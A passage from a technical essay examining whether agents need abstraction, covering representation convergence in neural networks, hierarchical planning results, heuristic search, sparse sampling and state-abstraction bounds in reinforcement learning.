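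Another reason the pixel game is a weak test of the hypothesis is that its starting colours are random, so no pixel carries information about any other and there is nothing for a natural latent to summarise. But the agents still benefit from abstractions, which come entirely from their goals. So even if Wentworth is right about natural abstractions, they can't be the only ones agents need.

Wentworth claims that, in practice, reasoning that is both efficient and correct will use natural abstractions. An agent could in principle do without them by simulating the world particle by particle, but this might take exponentially more computation or data. He adds that natural abstractions form a discrete set. Agents might track a gear's speed of rotation or its temperature, for example, but their choices should not be spread along a continuous range of mixtures of the two. This prediction is useful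 because researchers can check it without first agreeing on which agents count as general.

### Convergence among neural networks

Most of the direct evidence on convergence comes from neural networks. If the platonic representation hypothesis is right, networks' representations should become more alike as the networks grow, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huh and colleagues tested this. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for each caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the proportion of the ten that the two lists share, matching pictures to their captions. More capable language models scored higher.

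Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agree much less when the collection is larger. For one pair of models, the lists shared 13.5 per cent of their neighbours among 1,024 items, where chance gives about 1 per cent, and 0.8 per cent among 15 million items. In a small collection, there may be only a few other vehicles for a picture of a car to be near, so both models pick them. In a large one, the vision model picks cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks captions about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept their level of agreement as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

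Part of this drop comes from the size of the collection. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that the test becomes stricter as the collection grows if the number of neighbours stays at ten. Koepke and colleagues agree, and report that the score holds steady if each list always contains 1 per cent of the collection. But they think convergence on one representation would have to pass the strict test too.

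Other results are more favourable. Koepke and colleagues saw the benefit of stronger language models level off, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that it continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Even so, agreement between vision and language models stayed well below agreement between models of the same kind. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that also match human judgements. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) takes the internal direction that makes a text-only model produce a certain word, rotates it, and adds it to the representation of part of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. The second model then names a different object in that part of the image.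 This is good evidence that the two models use related codes, though the second model had also learned from text.

Similar networks needn't have learned the same thing about the world, because their design alone can make them alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and rescaling. The models scored 0.864 before training and 0.612 after, so training had made them less similar. That measure compares the whole arrangement of the representations, and the neighbour test seems less affected by network design. According to Koepke and colleagues, when Gröger and colleagues corrected for the size of the networks, most of the overall similarity disappeared but the similarity of neighbours remained.

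Another possible explanation is that the networks converged on the way people divide up the world at a human scale. People took the photographs and wrote the text, and they chose the same subjects for both, such as dogs, cars and kitchens. A defender of the platonic hypothesis could propose adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, but people also designed the instruments that collect these data and decided where to point them. Networks trained on simulations of physics far from everyday scales would be a better test, because familiar categories don't help there. The objection is weaker for the gas example, since collisions scramble the molecules regardless of who is watching, although an observer still has to choose which quantities to average.

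An agent's need for abstraction doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. If the world allowed several equally good summaries, different agents might settle on different ones, and each would still be better off than an agent with none.

### Chaos and ciphers

In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they dominate. One example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and keeping only the fractional part. In binary, the first digit after the point shows whether the number is in the lower or upper half of the range, and each step removes that digit and moves the rest one place to the left. An agent that has stored ten digits knows which half the number is in now and for the next nine steps, but after that it can only guess. To predict 99 steps ahead it needs 100 digits, so no summary of fixed size works for every prediction length. Each further digit also requires a measurement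 twice as precise, so even an agent with unlimited memory would soon be guessing.

Chaos can also make summaries easier. For nearly every starting number, the sequence spends half its time in each half of the range, so anyone who needs only long-run averages can ignore the digits. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which one component of the state stays fixed over some period while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The fixed component is then close to a natural latent between the beginning and the end of the period. A gas is such a system, so the chaos that makes its molecules unpredictable also lets an observer ignore them.

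Ciphers are hard to summarise for a different reason. A standard cipher can expand a key of 256 bits into a billion digits that look random. The key and a short program are a very compact description of these digits. But as far as anyone knows, someone who sees only the digits has no better practical way to find the key than trying up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷. Grouping the keys doesn't help, because a key with one wrong bit gives digits as useless as those from any other wrong key. In practice, an agent without the key can't use the regularity. Ciphers are artificial, and nobody knows how many natural systems have regularities this hard to find. Simon's worry applies to such systems too, since we would probably mistake them for noise.

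## Does abstraction make planning cheaper?

An agent may know exactly what each of its actions does and still not know which ones to take. Planning is the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. With three choices at each step, there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible sequences of 16 steps. An agent with unlimited time could check them all without abstraction. Whether a real agent needs abstraction to plan depends on how much of this search abstraction avoids, and on whether other methods avoid as much.

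### Solving a simpler problem first

ABSTRIPS, a program that Earl Sacerdoti described in 1974, solves a simplified problem and then fills in the detail. Planners of this kind describe each action by its effects and its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it. For example, a robot can push a box into the next room only if the door is open. ABSTRIPS ranks preconditions by how critical they are and first plans with only the most critical. It might start by planning to push the box through three rooms, ignoring the doors. It then restores the other preconditions one rank at a time and inserts actions that satisfy them, such as opening each door before the box gets there. Researchers call this process refinement, and the series of simplified problems a hierarchy.

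Which details a planner can leave until later depends on the task. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, points out that a robot that only has to move boxes can treat doors as a detail, because it can open them on the way, but a robot that has to close a particular door can't, because it may have to plan a route to get there. His program ALPINE therefore builds a new abstraction hierarchy for each problem.

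Suppose the robot's 16-step plan passes through a known subgoal after every four steps. The planner then has four separate problems with 3⁴, or 81, sequences each, for a total of 324. Usually it also has to find the subgoals. Finding them with a four-step abstract plan, again with three choices per step, adds another 81 sequences, bringing the total to 405. This is about 100,000 times fewer than the 43 million sequences without subgoals, because the planner adds the numbers of sequences for the four parts instead of multiplying them.

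### From exponential to linear

With one level of abstraction, the search still grows exponentially, but with the square root of the plan's length. If there are three choices at each step, a 64-step plan is one of about 3 × 10³⁰ possible sequences. With one abstract level, the planner finds an abstract plan of eight steps and then solves eight more problems of eight steps, which makes 59,049 sequences in all. Korf (1987) and Knoblock's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1991) showed that several levels can make the search grow only linearly with the length of the plan. If each level doubles the length of the plan above it, the planner reaches 64 steps by solving 63 two-step problems with nine sequences each, or 567 sequences in all. A 128-step plan needs 1,143.

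Knoblock's result depends on five conditions, which Montgomery and Durfee (1993) quote in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*. The number of levels must grow with the logarithm of the plan's length, and each level must lengthen the plan by the same factor. The separate problems within a level must be equally large. The final plan may be longer than the shortest possible one only by a constant factor. The planner must also never backtrack, which means abandoning an abstract plan, or a part it has already filled in, because a later part turns out to be impossible. This last condition requires the downward refinement property, which means that if the problem has a solution, the planner can fill in every abstract plan. Knoblock judged in *A Theory of Abstraction for Hierarchical Planning* (1990) that the assumptions behind his analysis "would be difficult to guarantee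 in general".

The Tower of Hanoi meets all five. The player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A planner can first ignore every disc except the largest, which takes one move. Restoring the next disc gives a plan of three moves, and restoring another gives seven. When Montgomery and Durfee timed a program on puzzles of different sizes, its running time grew exponentially with solution length when it planned without abstraction, and linearly when it planned with abstraction. They also note that separate processors could work on different parts of the plan at the same time, which would make the time grow only with the logarithm of the plan's length.

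The puzzle makes abstraction look more effective than it is, however. Its shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each extra disc, so 20 discs take more than a million moves, and even a search that is linear in the length of the solution is exponential in the number of discs. The reduction in search also depends on the kind of search that abstraction replaces. In *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi* (Knoblock, 1990), the reduction was exponential compared with breadth-first search, which examines every sequence of one length before trying longer ones. It was smaller compared with depth-first search, which follows one sequence as far as it can and backs up only when it gets stuck. The figure of 43 million is for a planner with no information about where to look.

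Still, these results establish the weakest version of the claim that intelligence needs abstraction, because some agents plan with far less computation when they have a suitable hierarchy.

### When an abstract plan leads nowhere

If the hiker plans to cross the bridge and finds that it has washed away, she has to discard the abstract plan and any details she has worked out for it. Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* describes the downward refinement property as a strong requirement that hierarchies seldom meet in practice. In their experiments, abstraction made planning more efficient only when the planner could fill in most of its abstract plans. When it could not, abstraction sometimes made planning slower.

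Bacchus and Yang's model gives each abstract plan the same probability p of having a workable refinement at the next level down. The search is linear when p is close to 1, because the planner rarely has to go back. It is also linear when p is close to 0, because the planner can reject nearly every wrong plan at once. For values in between, the planner often refines a wrong plan through several levels before it fails, and the expected amount of search can even be somewhat higher than without abstraction. *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* describes the change between these ranges of p as a phase boundary.

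In the 16-step example, the planner may have to try combinations of fillings if the way it fills one gap affects whether it can fill the next. The four gaps have 81⁴ combinations, or about 43 million, the same number as in a search without abstraction. If the abstract plan is wrong, the planner does all that work and still has to start on another abstract plan.

Dividing a problem into parts also reduces the search less when some of the parts interact or when they differ in size. If two of the four gaps affect each other, the planner has to treat them as one eight-step problem, with 6,561 sequences instead of 162. If a single gap takes 13 of the 16 steps, that gap alone has about 1.6 million possible sequences.

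ALPINE chooses its levels of abstraction so that filling in detail never undoes what the abstract plan has achieved. In Knoblock's tests, the program took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds to build a hierarchy, and the planner that used these hierarchies found shorter plans with much less search. But ALPINE's rule doesn't guarantee that the detail can be filled in.

### One row of switches, two hierarchies

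Backstrom and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, prove that a hierarchy can make planning exponentially less efficient even if the planner can always turn an abstract plan into a detailed one. Their example works like a column of n switches arranged in pairs, all off at the start. The agent can flip the two switches in the bottom pair at any time. Every higher pair has a light switch, which can be flipped only while both switches in the pair below are on, and a dark switch, which can be flipped only while both are off. The goal is to turn on both switches in the top pair.

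With four switches, an agent that starts with the dark switch at the top needs four steps. The bottom pair is already off, so the agent flips the dark switch, turns on the two bottom switches and flips the light one. An agent that starts with the light switch needs six steps, because it has to turn on the bottom pair, flip the light switch, turn the bottom pair off again and then flip the dark one.

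Backstrom and Jonsson compare two hierarchies that differ only in which switch of each pair they treat as more important. In the dark-first hierarchy, the simplest version of the problem contains only the dark switch at the top, so the first plan is to flip it. The next version adds the light switch beside it, and the plan becomes "dark, then light". After that, the planner can insert steps but can't change this order. The light-first hierarchy fixes the opposite order in the same way. Both hierarchies have the downward refinement property, because the agent can always set the lower switches as the higher ones require, and both satisfy ALPINE's rule.

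The dark-first hierarchy produces an n-step plan that flips each switch once. With the light-first hierarchy, the planner has to turn the pair below fully on and then fully off, and each of those changes requires doing the same to the next pair down. If Lₙ is the length of this plan for n switches, then L₂ = 2 and Lₙ = 2 + 2Lₙ₋₂, which gives Lₙ = 2^(n/2+1) − 2. For 20 switches, the dark-first plan has 20 steps and the light-first plan has 2,046. For 40 switches, the dark-first plan has 40 steps and the light-first plan has more than two million, even though the planner fills every gap in the shortest way available.

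This is compatible with Knoblock's result, which requires the final plan to be nearly as short as possible, a condition the light-first hierarchy doesn't meet. But that condition is hard to check in advance, because the planner would need to know roughly how long the shortest plan is.

SNLP, a standard planner of the time that uses no hierarchy, finds a shortest plan for the switches in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It wasn't designed for switches and needs only a general rule of thumb, to use an action already in the plan, where possible, before adding a new one. So on this family of problems, a planner without abstraction is exponentially faster than one with the wrong abstraction.

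Neither ALPINE nor HIGHPOINT, Bacchus and Yang's improved version, reliably avoids bad hierarchies. ALPINE picks between the two arbitrarily. HIGHPOINT selects levels that the planner is most likely to be able to fill in, but for the switches that probability is 1 under either hierarchy. Backstrom and Jonsson prove that, among the hierarchies ALPINE's rule permits, it is NP-hard to choose one that leaves a shortest plan within reach. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every problem, or even guarantee plans within a constant factor of the shortest. The proof uses problems in which the hierarchy commits the planner to one of two methods before it can tell which gives the shorter plan. Finding out would require computing the smallest number of sets that together cover a given collection, a well-known hard problem.

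These results cover only the worst case and one way of building hierarchies, and Backstrom and Jonsson still regard abstraction as a powerful tool for many problems. The results matter more for an agent like Konidaris's robot, which has to form its own abstractions for each new task. Finding a good hierarchy is itself a search, so abstraction reduces the robot's total computation only if that search takes less computation than the hierarchy saves.

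### Abstraction and informed search

Even a good abstraction may save little time if the planner's search is already well directed. Hoffmann, Sabharwal and Domshlak (2006), in *Friends or Foes?*, tried to use abstraction to speed up programs that find the shortest possible plan. In one of their test problems, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. Stopping in a third city does not help a package get from its origin to its destination, so they merged all its positions outside those two cities into one. With ten cities of two locations each and six packages, this divides the number of states by more than 16 million without changing the length of the shortest plan. Yet SATPLAN'04, which had won the 2004 competition for planners of this kind, ran no faster.

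Hoffmann and colleagues then tested abstraction on 17 sets of problems from planning competitions. They used the best of several abstractions for each problem and didn't count the time taken to construct them. Despite these advantages, abstraction made SATPLAN'04 consistently faster on only one set, in which satellites turn to photograph targets. By contrast, abstraction helped a planner that searched blindly on all seven sets for which that planner gave usable results.

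Hoffmann and colleagues begin their explanation with heuristic search, which uses estimates of the distance to the goal to decide which states to examine next. With perfect estimates, a planner would examine only the states along a shortest path, and no abstraction could improve on that. SATPLAN'04 instead proves that no plan of a given length exists, then tries a greater length. For most of the combinations they studied, they prove that abstraction can't shorten the shortest such proof either, and can make it exponentially longer.

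Abstraction may still help in ordinary cases, because this result concerns the best case, whereas real estimates are imperfect and real programs don't find the shortest proofs. The result suggests that abstraction helps less when the search is better informed, and the experiments fit this. Hoffmann and colleagues kept adding cities to the delivery problem, so that more positions became irrelevant to each package. SATPLAN'04 was faster with the abstraction once fewer than about 42 per cent of the facts mattered, while the blind planner was much faster with it throughout.

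Abstraction is more useful for proving that something is impossible. Engineers who verify computer hardware want to show that a circuit can never reach a faulty state, and if a simplified version can't reach it, the real circuit can't either. Suppose they want to check that an adding circuit gives an odd sum when exactly one input is odd and an even sum otherwise. Two 64-bit inputs have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, but only the last bit of each affects whether the sum is odd, so checking four cases is enough. Hoffmann and colleagues think that artificial control systems often have this modular structure, while the physical situations in planning problems usually don't. If they are right, an agent moving through the physical world may gain less from merging states than the circuit example suggests.

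### Abstractions as distance estimates

The estimates that guide heuristic search often come from abstractions. *A New Result on the Complexity* (Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta, 2018) describes how a planner can get them from a relaxed problem, a version of the real one with some constraints removed. For example, the hiker could ignore the river and measure the straight line to her camp. Every real route is also allowed in the relaxed problem, so the shortest relaxed route is never longer than the shortest real one.

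The A* algorithm next examines the state with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. If the estimates never exceed the true distances, the first complete path it selects is a shortest one. Estimates from relaxed problems are also monotone, meaning that one step never lowers the estimate by more than one. A* therefore never has to re-examine a state after finding a shorter path to it.

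Refinement uses the abstract solution as an outline of the real plan, but A* uses only the solution's length. If the hiker's straight line crosses the river where nobody could wade, a refinement planner has to repair or discard its outline, while A* only has to examine some places along the bank before it tries the bridge. A bad abstraction therefore slows A* without making its plan worse, whereas the light-first hierarchy made the plan for the switches worse.

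Abstraction can make A* much slower. In a common relaxation, actions never make any fact false, so a truck that drives away also remains where it was. For the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, this relaxation gives an estimate of ten moves, but the puzzle takes 1,023. The planner also has to solve the relaxed problem again for every state it examines, so the relaxed problem must be very easy.

Alternatively, the planner can calculate all distances in a simplified problem once and keep them in a table. Korf found shortest solutions to Rubik's Cube this way. He conjectured that the number of positions the search examines is roughly the number it would examine without a table, divided by the size of the table. If so, doubling the table only halves the search. This helps a lot when memory is plentiful, but it falls far short of turning an exponential search into a linear one.

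Distance estimates have largely replaced refinement in planning research, although refinement remains common in programs that find routes across maps. This change makes it harder to say whether a planner works without abstraction, because a program that searches through fully detailed states may still use a simplified problem to decide where to search. SNLP's rule about reusing actions is a clearer case of guidance without a simplified problem.

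### Planning by sampling

A planner can also cope with an enormous number of states by looking at very few of them. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) assumes that the agent has a simulator. Given a state and an action, the simulator returns a reward and a next state drawn at random with the right probabilities. The agent doesn't need a table of those probabilities, and it never treats two different states as the same.

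To choose an action, the agent tries each of its k actions C times in the simulator, starting from its present state. It does the same from every resulting state until it has looked H steps ahead. It then works backwards, estimating the value of each action as its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the C states that followed, and the value of each state as that of its best action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate in its present state, observes where it ends up and plans again from there.

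The number of samples grows as (kC)^H, where k is the number of actions, C is the number of samples of each action, and H is the number of steps. With two actions, ten samples of each and ten steps, that is 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so the figure is the same for a forest with eight million states and for one with infinitely many. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollsters ask and hardly at all on the size of the country, because they only need an average.

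The search tree grows exponentially with the horizon, and a guaranteed result requires an extremely large one. Suppose there are two actions, γ is 0.9, and the agent may fall short of the best policy by a tenth of the highest value any policy could have. Kearns and colleagues then prove their guarantee for a search that looks 79 steps ahead and samples each action about 55 billion times at every state, which produces a tree of roughly 10⁸⁷² states. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, and Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation, such as sampling less at later steps, but these don't remove the exponential growth.

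Kearns and colleagues also prove that no planner can avoid this exponential growth without further assumptions. In their example, an agent makes a series of choices between left and right, and only one path, picked at random, ends in a reward. With 50 choices there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible paths, and an agent that can only run the simulator has to try a large share of them. The same limit applies to an agent that forms abstractions, because however it groups the paths, those without the reward provide no information about which group contains it. Abstraction makes long plans feasible only if it brings in knowledge about how the problem is organised, such as the fact that every route to the camp crosses the bridge.

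Sparse sampling shows that an agent doesn't need a small number of states to plan, at least when its goals are only a few steps away. The agent ignores most possibilities instead of merging them, much as Leung's driver ignores one possible fault in his car. But the simulator still has to be stored somewhere, and Kearns and colleagues suggest viewing it as a "compact" representation of the MDP. It can take far fewer bits than a list of every case, as the rules of long multiplication do. Sparse sampling therefore leaves open whether an agent needs a description that is small in bits.

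The practical claim is therefore most convincing for distant goals. The hiker's camp is hundreds of steps away, and no computer could search that far ahead one small movement at a time with only a simulator to guide it. She could choose among larger actions, set herself subgoals, or look a few steps ahead and then estimate how good each resulting position is. Kearns and colleagues mention that their algorithm can use such estimates at the edge of its search tree. Like AlphaZero, she would have to generalise from positions she has met to new ones. A long-range planner is thus very likely to use some compact summary of the problem, but the summary need not be a hierarchy or a small set of abstract states. The planners discussed here also each start with a correct description or simulator of their actions, which an agent in a new environment would first have to learn.

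## Does abstraction make learning from limited experience possible?

An agent in a new environment first has to find out what its actions do, and experience is usually harder to get than computation. A faster computer lets an agent compare more plans in the same time, but an agent learning which treatments work still has to wait to see whether patients recover. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because it had the rules of chess and could play itself as fast as its computers ran. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists clinical trials, online advertising and autonomous systems as areas where collecting enough data can be too expensive, slow or risky.

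An agent that treats two situations as one can apply what it learns in either to both. *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task* gives the example of someone who realises that two campus cafeterias always have the same menu. If they hear that one is serving a favourite dish, they can go to whichever is closer.

### The price of an unstructured world

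Suppose an MDP has S states, A actions, discount factor γ, and rewards between 0 and 1. One sample consists of trying one action in one state and observing the result. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Azar and Munos (2012) proved that any method that reliably estimates the value of every action to within ε in every such MDP needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also showed that a known method needs no more than this. According to Chen and colleagues, the same minimum applies to learning a policy that is within ε of the best. This minimum holds even if the agent can sample any state without having to travel there.

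For a problem with a million states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1 (1 per cent of the highest possible value), the formula gives 4 × 10¹¹ samples, leaving out constants. At one sample per second, that would take nearly 13,000 years. With 100 abstract states, the formula gives 4 × 10⁷ samples, or about 15 months. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) proves a minimum with an explicit constant of 1/12,288, which reduces these times to about a year and just under an hour. With or without the constant, the smaller problem needs about one ten-thousandth of the experience.

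So many samples are needed because small differences in probability can matter a great deal over time. For example, a fishing spot might yield a reward of 1 per step until the fish leave for good. If they stay with probability 96.3 per cent at each step, the spot's value is 7.50. At 96.7 per cent, it is 7.71. To estimate the value to within 0.1, an agent has to distinguish these two probabilities, which takes thousands of samples. In the MDPs that Chen and colleagues use for their proof, nearly every state resembles such a spot, with a choice of baits. At most one bait at one spot is slightly better than the usual one, and no spot provides information about any other, so the agent has to test every bait at every spot.

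The hiker's forest is much easier to learn, because what she learns about one stretch of river usually holds for the next. The bound also requires good behaviour in every state, including those she will never visit. It therefore shows that an agent needs some assumption about how its experiences relate, but not that the assumption must group states. She could, for instance, restrict herself to 50 policies, try each repeatedly and keep the best. The number of trials would depend on the 50 policies, not on the size of the forest. Similarly, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a minimum number of samples that depends on the complexity of the set of policies an agent chooses from, with no term for the number of states.

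### Rules for merging states

The figure for 100 abstract states assumes that the agent already has a suitable grouping. Li, Walsh and Littman gave the standard account of such groupings in 2006, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes it as a unified treatment of earlier proposals. Their strictest main rule, bisimulation, compares rewards and transitions, while the loosest compares only the best action in each state. An intermediate rule merges states with the same action values. The value of an action, written Q*(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

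Suppose every action in one state gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the task, while every action in another leads to a reward of 1 on the next step. With γ at 0.9, all these actions have a value of 0.9, so the value rule merges the two states, while bisimulation keeps them separate. The value rule and the best-action rule differ in Upworld, a grid ten cells high and four wide where the agent earns rewards at the top. All the cells in a row have the same action values, so the value rule reduces the 40 states to ten. It would still produce ten if the grid were a million cells wide. The best-action rule reduces them to one because "up" is the best action in every cell.

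These exact rules have two drawbacks. An agent often has to solve the problem before it can tell which states have equal values, and by then it no longer needs the grouping. In many environments, no two states are exactly alike. To avoid both drawbacks, *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) allows a tolerance δ, so that two states can share a group if their values for each action differ by at most δ.

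They prove that the best policy for the abstract problem then loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ)² in the detailed one. Averaging over a group distorts an action's value by at most δ/(1 − γ), including the errors from later steps. The best action may be undervalued by that much and another overvalued by the same amount, so a single wrong choice loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The agent can make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses gives the bound.

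The guarantee is useful only when the grouped states are very similar. With γ at 0.95, no policy can be worth more than 20, and the bound is 800δ, so the bound guarantees nothing once δ reaches 0.025. Abel and colleagues used this value of γ to test their rule on five small problems. In one with 626 states, where a taxi picks up and delivers passengers, merging states did not reduce performance up to a tolerance of about 0.025. Beyond that, performance fell sharply because grouping removed information the taxi needed to complete its task. In an MDP with 100 randomly connected states, no two states had equal action values, and the policy became gradually worse as the groups grew. But Abel and colleagues solved each problem before grouping its states, so their experiments measure how much grouping reduces performance, not how much experience an agent would save by learning a grouping.

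Grouping states by similar rewards and transitions is more practical, because an agent can estimate these without first solving the problem. But the corresponding bound is much weaker because it grows with the number of detailed states. With a million states and γ = 0.95, it guarantees nothing unless δ is below about 10⁻⁹. Estimating a probability that precisely could take more than 10¹⁷ samples.

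### Searching by warm and cold

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) derives a bound without this dependence on the number of states, and uses it to argue that small abstractions help agents cope with larger tasks than those they trained on. Its main example is the children's game of hot and cold on an infinite grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right and never sees its position. After each move, it learns only whether it is closer to the goal (warm) or farther away (cold). In training, it starts within three steps of the goal, at one of 24 positions. In testing, it starts much farther away, for example 50 steps.

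A list of the best move for each training position would be useless at that distance. But if a step up and a step to the right were both warm, the goal lies up and to the right, whether it is three steps away or 3,000. Mustakim and Lehnert point out that the agent only has to sort its past moves and signals into eight directions of movement. Those eight abstract states are enough for the agent to reach the goal in nearly the shortest possible time from anywhere on the grid.

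In their experiment, Mustakim and Lehnert used a record of the agent's last few moves and signals as its abstract state, rather than the eight directions, and varied the length of this record. They listed every record that could arise within a fixed number of steps from the training positions, and counted how often each move was best after a given record. In the tests, the agent chose its moves with probabilities given by these counts. If a record wasn't on the list, the agent moved at random.

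From 50 steps away, the agent made the fewest mistakes when it remembered four steps. One or two steps contained too little information about the direction of the goal. With more than four, the agent more often met records it had no entry for, and random moves caused most of its extra mistakes. When it started at the training distances, it made only about two mistakes, which are hard to avoid because it needs a couple of moves to get its bearings. The agent made more mistakes when it started farther away, but not more in proportion to the distance.

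The bound divides the agent's loss in the test into two parts. Approximation error arises because merged histories differ in their rewards or in what follows them. Estimation error arises because the abstract problem looks different in training and testing. Each part is the error in predicted rewards plus γV/2 times the error in predicted transitions, where V is the highest possible value. Mustakim and Lehnert weight these errors by how often the agent would visit each state, once under the best policy and once under its own. They add the results and divide the sum by 1 − γ.

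Because of this weighting, the agent can merge states that the stricter rules keep apart. Suppose it must walk down a long corridor to a reward. Each position has a different value because it is a different distance from the reward, so the value rule merges none of them. Mustakim and Lehnert's rule needs only two abstract states, "at the goal" and "not there yet". The second state gives poor predictions just before the goal, but the agent spends only one step there.

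### Is a small abstract space necessary?

Mustakim and Lehnert say their analysis "suggests" that an agent must work with a small, finite set of abstract states to generalise to more complex tasks. Their main theorem can't establish this, because it is an upper bound on loss. The loss must be low if a small abstract space makes the bound low, but it may still be low if a large space makes the bound high. To prove necessity, they would need a lower bound on loss that applies to every agent with a large abstract space.

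Even their formula for the size of the space doesn't set a fixed limit on it. For n abstract states, A actions and T training steps, the approximation term is 1/nᴬ, and the term for unfamiliar abstract states is (n − 1)/(T + n − 1). With four actions and no other source of loss, the sum is lowest at about five abstract states after 1,000 steps and about 21 after a million. These numbers are illustrative, because the formula leaves out constants and assumes that visit frequencies in training and testing are random draws.

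Mustakim and Lehnert argue separately for finiteness. An agent could encounter infinitely many histories but experiences only finitely many, so they conclude that it can act well after all of them only if it sorts them into finitely many abstract states. They overlook rules that apply to infinitely many cases without merging them. In the warm-and-cold game, an agent could count its steps and work out what each signal implies about the row and column of the goal. For example, if a step to the right is cold, the goal isn't to the right of where the agent was. The counts can grow without limit, so this agent has infinitely many possible internal states, but its program, like the one for long multiplication, takes few bits to write down and works at any distance.

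The experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Each step combines one of four moves with one of two signals, so there are up to 4,096 different four-step records, far fewer than the positions on an infinite grid but many more than the 24 training positions. Whether longer records fail also depends on what the agent does when a record isn't on its list. Mustakim and Lehnert made it move at random and didn't test having it use the most similar record on the list, so the experiment shows only that longer records do badly without some other way to generalise.

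An agent can also generalize by using features, which are numbers that describe a state and an action. It estimates the action's value by multiplying each feature by a learned weight and adding the results, so what it learns in one state applies to all the others. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, cite a result by Wen and Van Roy that in environments without chance, if such a sum gives the optimal action values exactly, the agent can learn the best policy from a number of samples that grows only polynomially. This agent needs a small set of features, but it doesn't need to merge any states.

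### When a good abstraction is hard to find or not enough

Finding the best grouping of states or the best set of options is NP-hard in general, and so is choosing a planning hierarchy. An agent can settle for a good grouping instead of the best one, but it still needs experience to find it, because it can't learn that two states behave alike without trying both.

A badly chosen abstraction can leave the agent worse off than none. Jong, Hester and Stone found in 2008 that badly chosen options slow learning. One reason is that every option adds a choice to evaluate, so an agent with four moves and four options has twice as many choices in each state as an agent with only the moves. Options also change where an agent goes while it explores. If the hiker has learned "cross the river" and her new camp is on the west bank, each time she tries it, she ends up on the wrong side and has to walk back.

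A good representation may not be enough either. Du and colleagues prove that an agent may have to try an exponential number of paths even if its features predict the value of every action under every policy to within a small error. They use the kind of tree that Kearns and colleagues used for planning, where only one of the 2⁵⁰ paths through 50 choices ends in a reward. Each state's features are a random vector nearly orthogonal to every other state's. For an error of 0.1, about 55,000 numbers per state are enough. An agent that already knows the rewarded path can easily express the values with these features, but the features don't help it find the path.

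The best-action rule fails in the same tree. At each level, only one state lies on the rewarded path. In the others, neither action can lead to the reward, so both are equally good. All the states at a level therefore share a best action, and the rule reduces the tree to 50 abstract states without any loss. An agent with this grouping has only 50 choices to learn, each "left" or "right", but it gets no reward until all 50 are correct, so it still faces 2⁵⁰ combinations. The formula for unstructured MDPs would give a far smaller number of samples for 50 states and two actions, but it doesn't apply because the abstract problem is no longer Markov. Whether the last choice is rewarded depends on all the earlier ones.

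These are worst cases, and small changes to the problem remove the difficulty. If each choice in the tree came with a warm or cold signal, the agent would make at most 50 mistakes before finding the path. It could also learn the path by watching someone else take it once. More generally, Du and colleagues note that an agent that can observe an expert may need exponentially fewer samples than one that learns from reward alone. Abstraction therefore makes learning from limited experience possible only if the agent also gets informative feedback, and in some problems the feedback matters more.

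### Carrying an abstraction to the next task

When an agent has to learn its own grouping of states, the learning may use most of the experience that the grouping could save on the first task, so the benefit comes in later tasks. Suppose ten tasks share the same million states and the same 100 useful groups. If the first task takes as much experience as it would without abstraction, and each of the other nine takes 10,000 times less, the total falls to about a tenth of what it would be without abstraction. With 1,000 such tasks, it falls to roughly a thousandth. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* measures the benefit of transfer as the expected time to solve a new task from scratch, divided by the expected time with information from an earlier task. This ratio leaves out the time spent on the earlier task, so it measures the benefit of already having an abstraction but not whether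 learning it was worthwhile.

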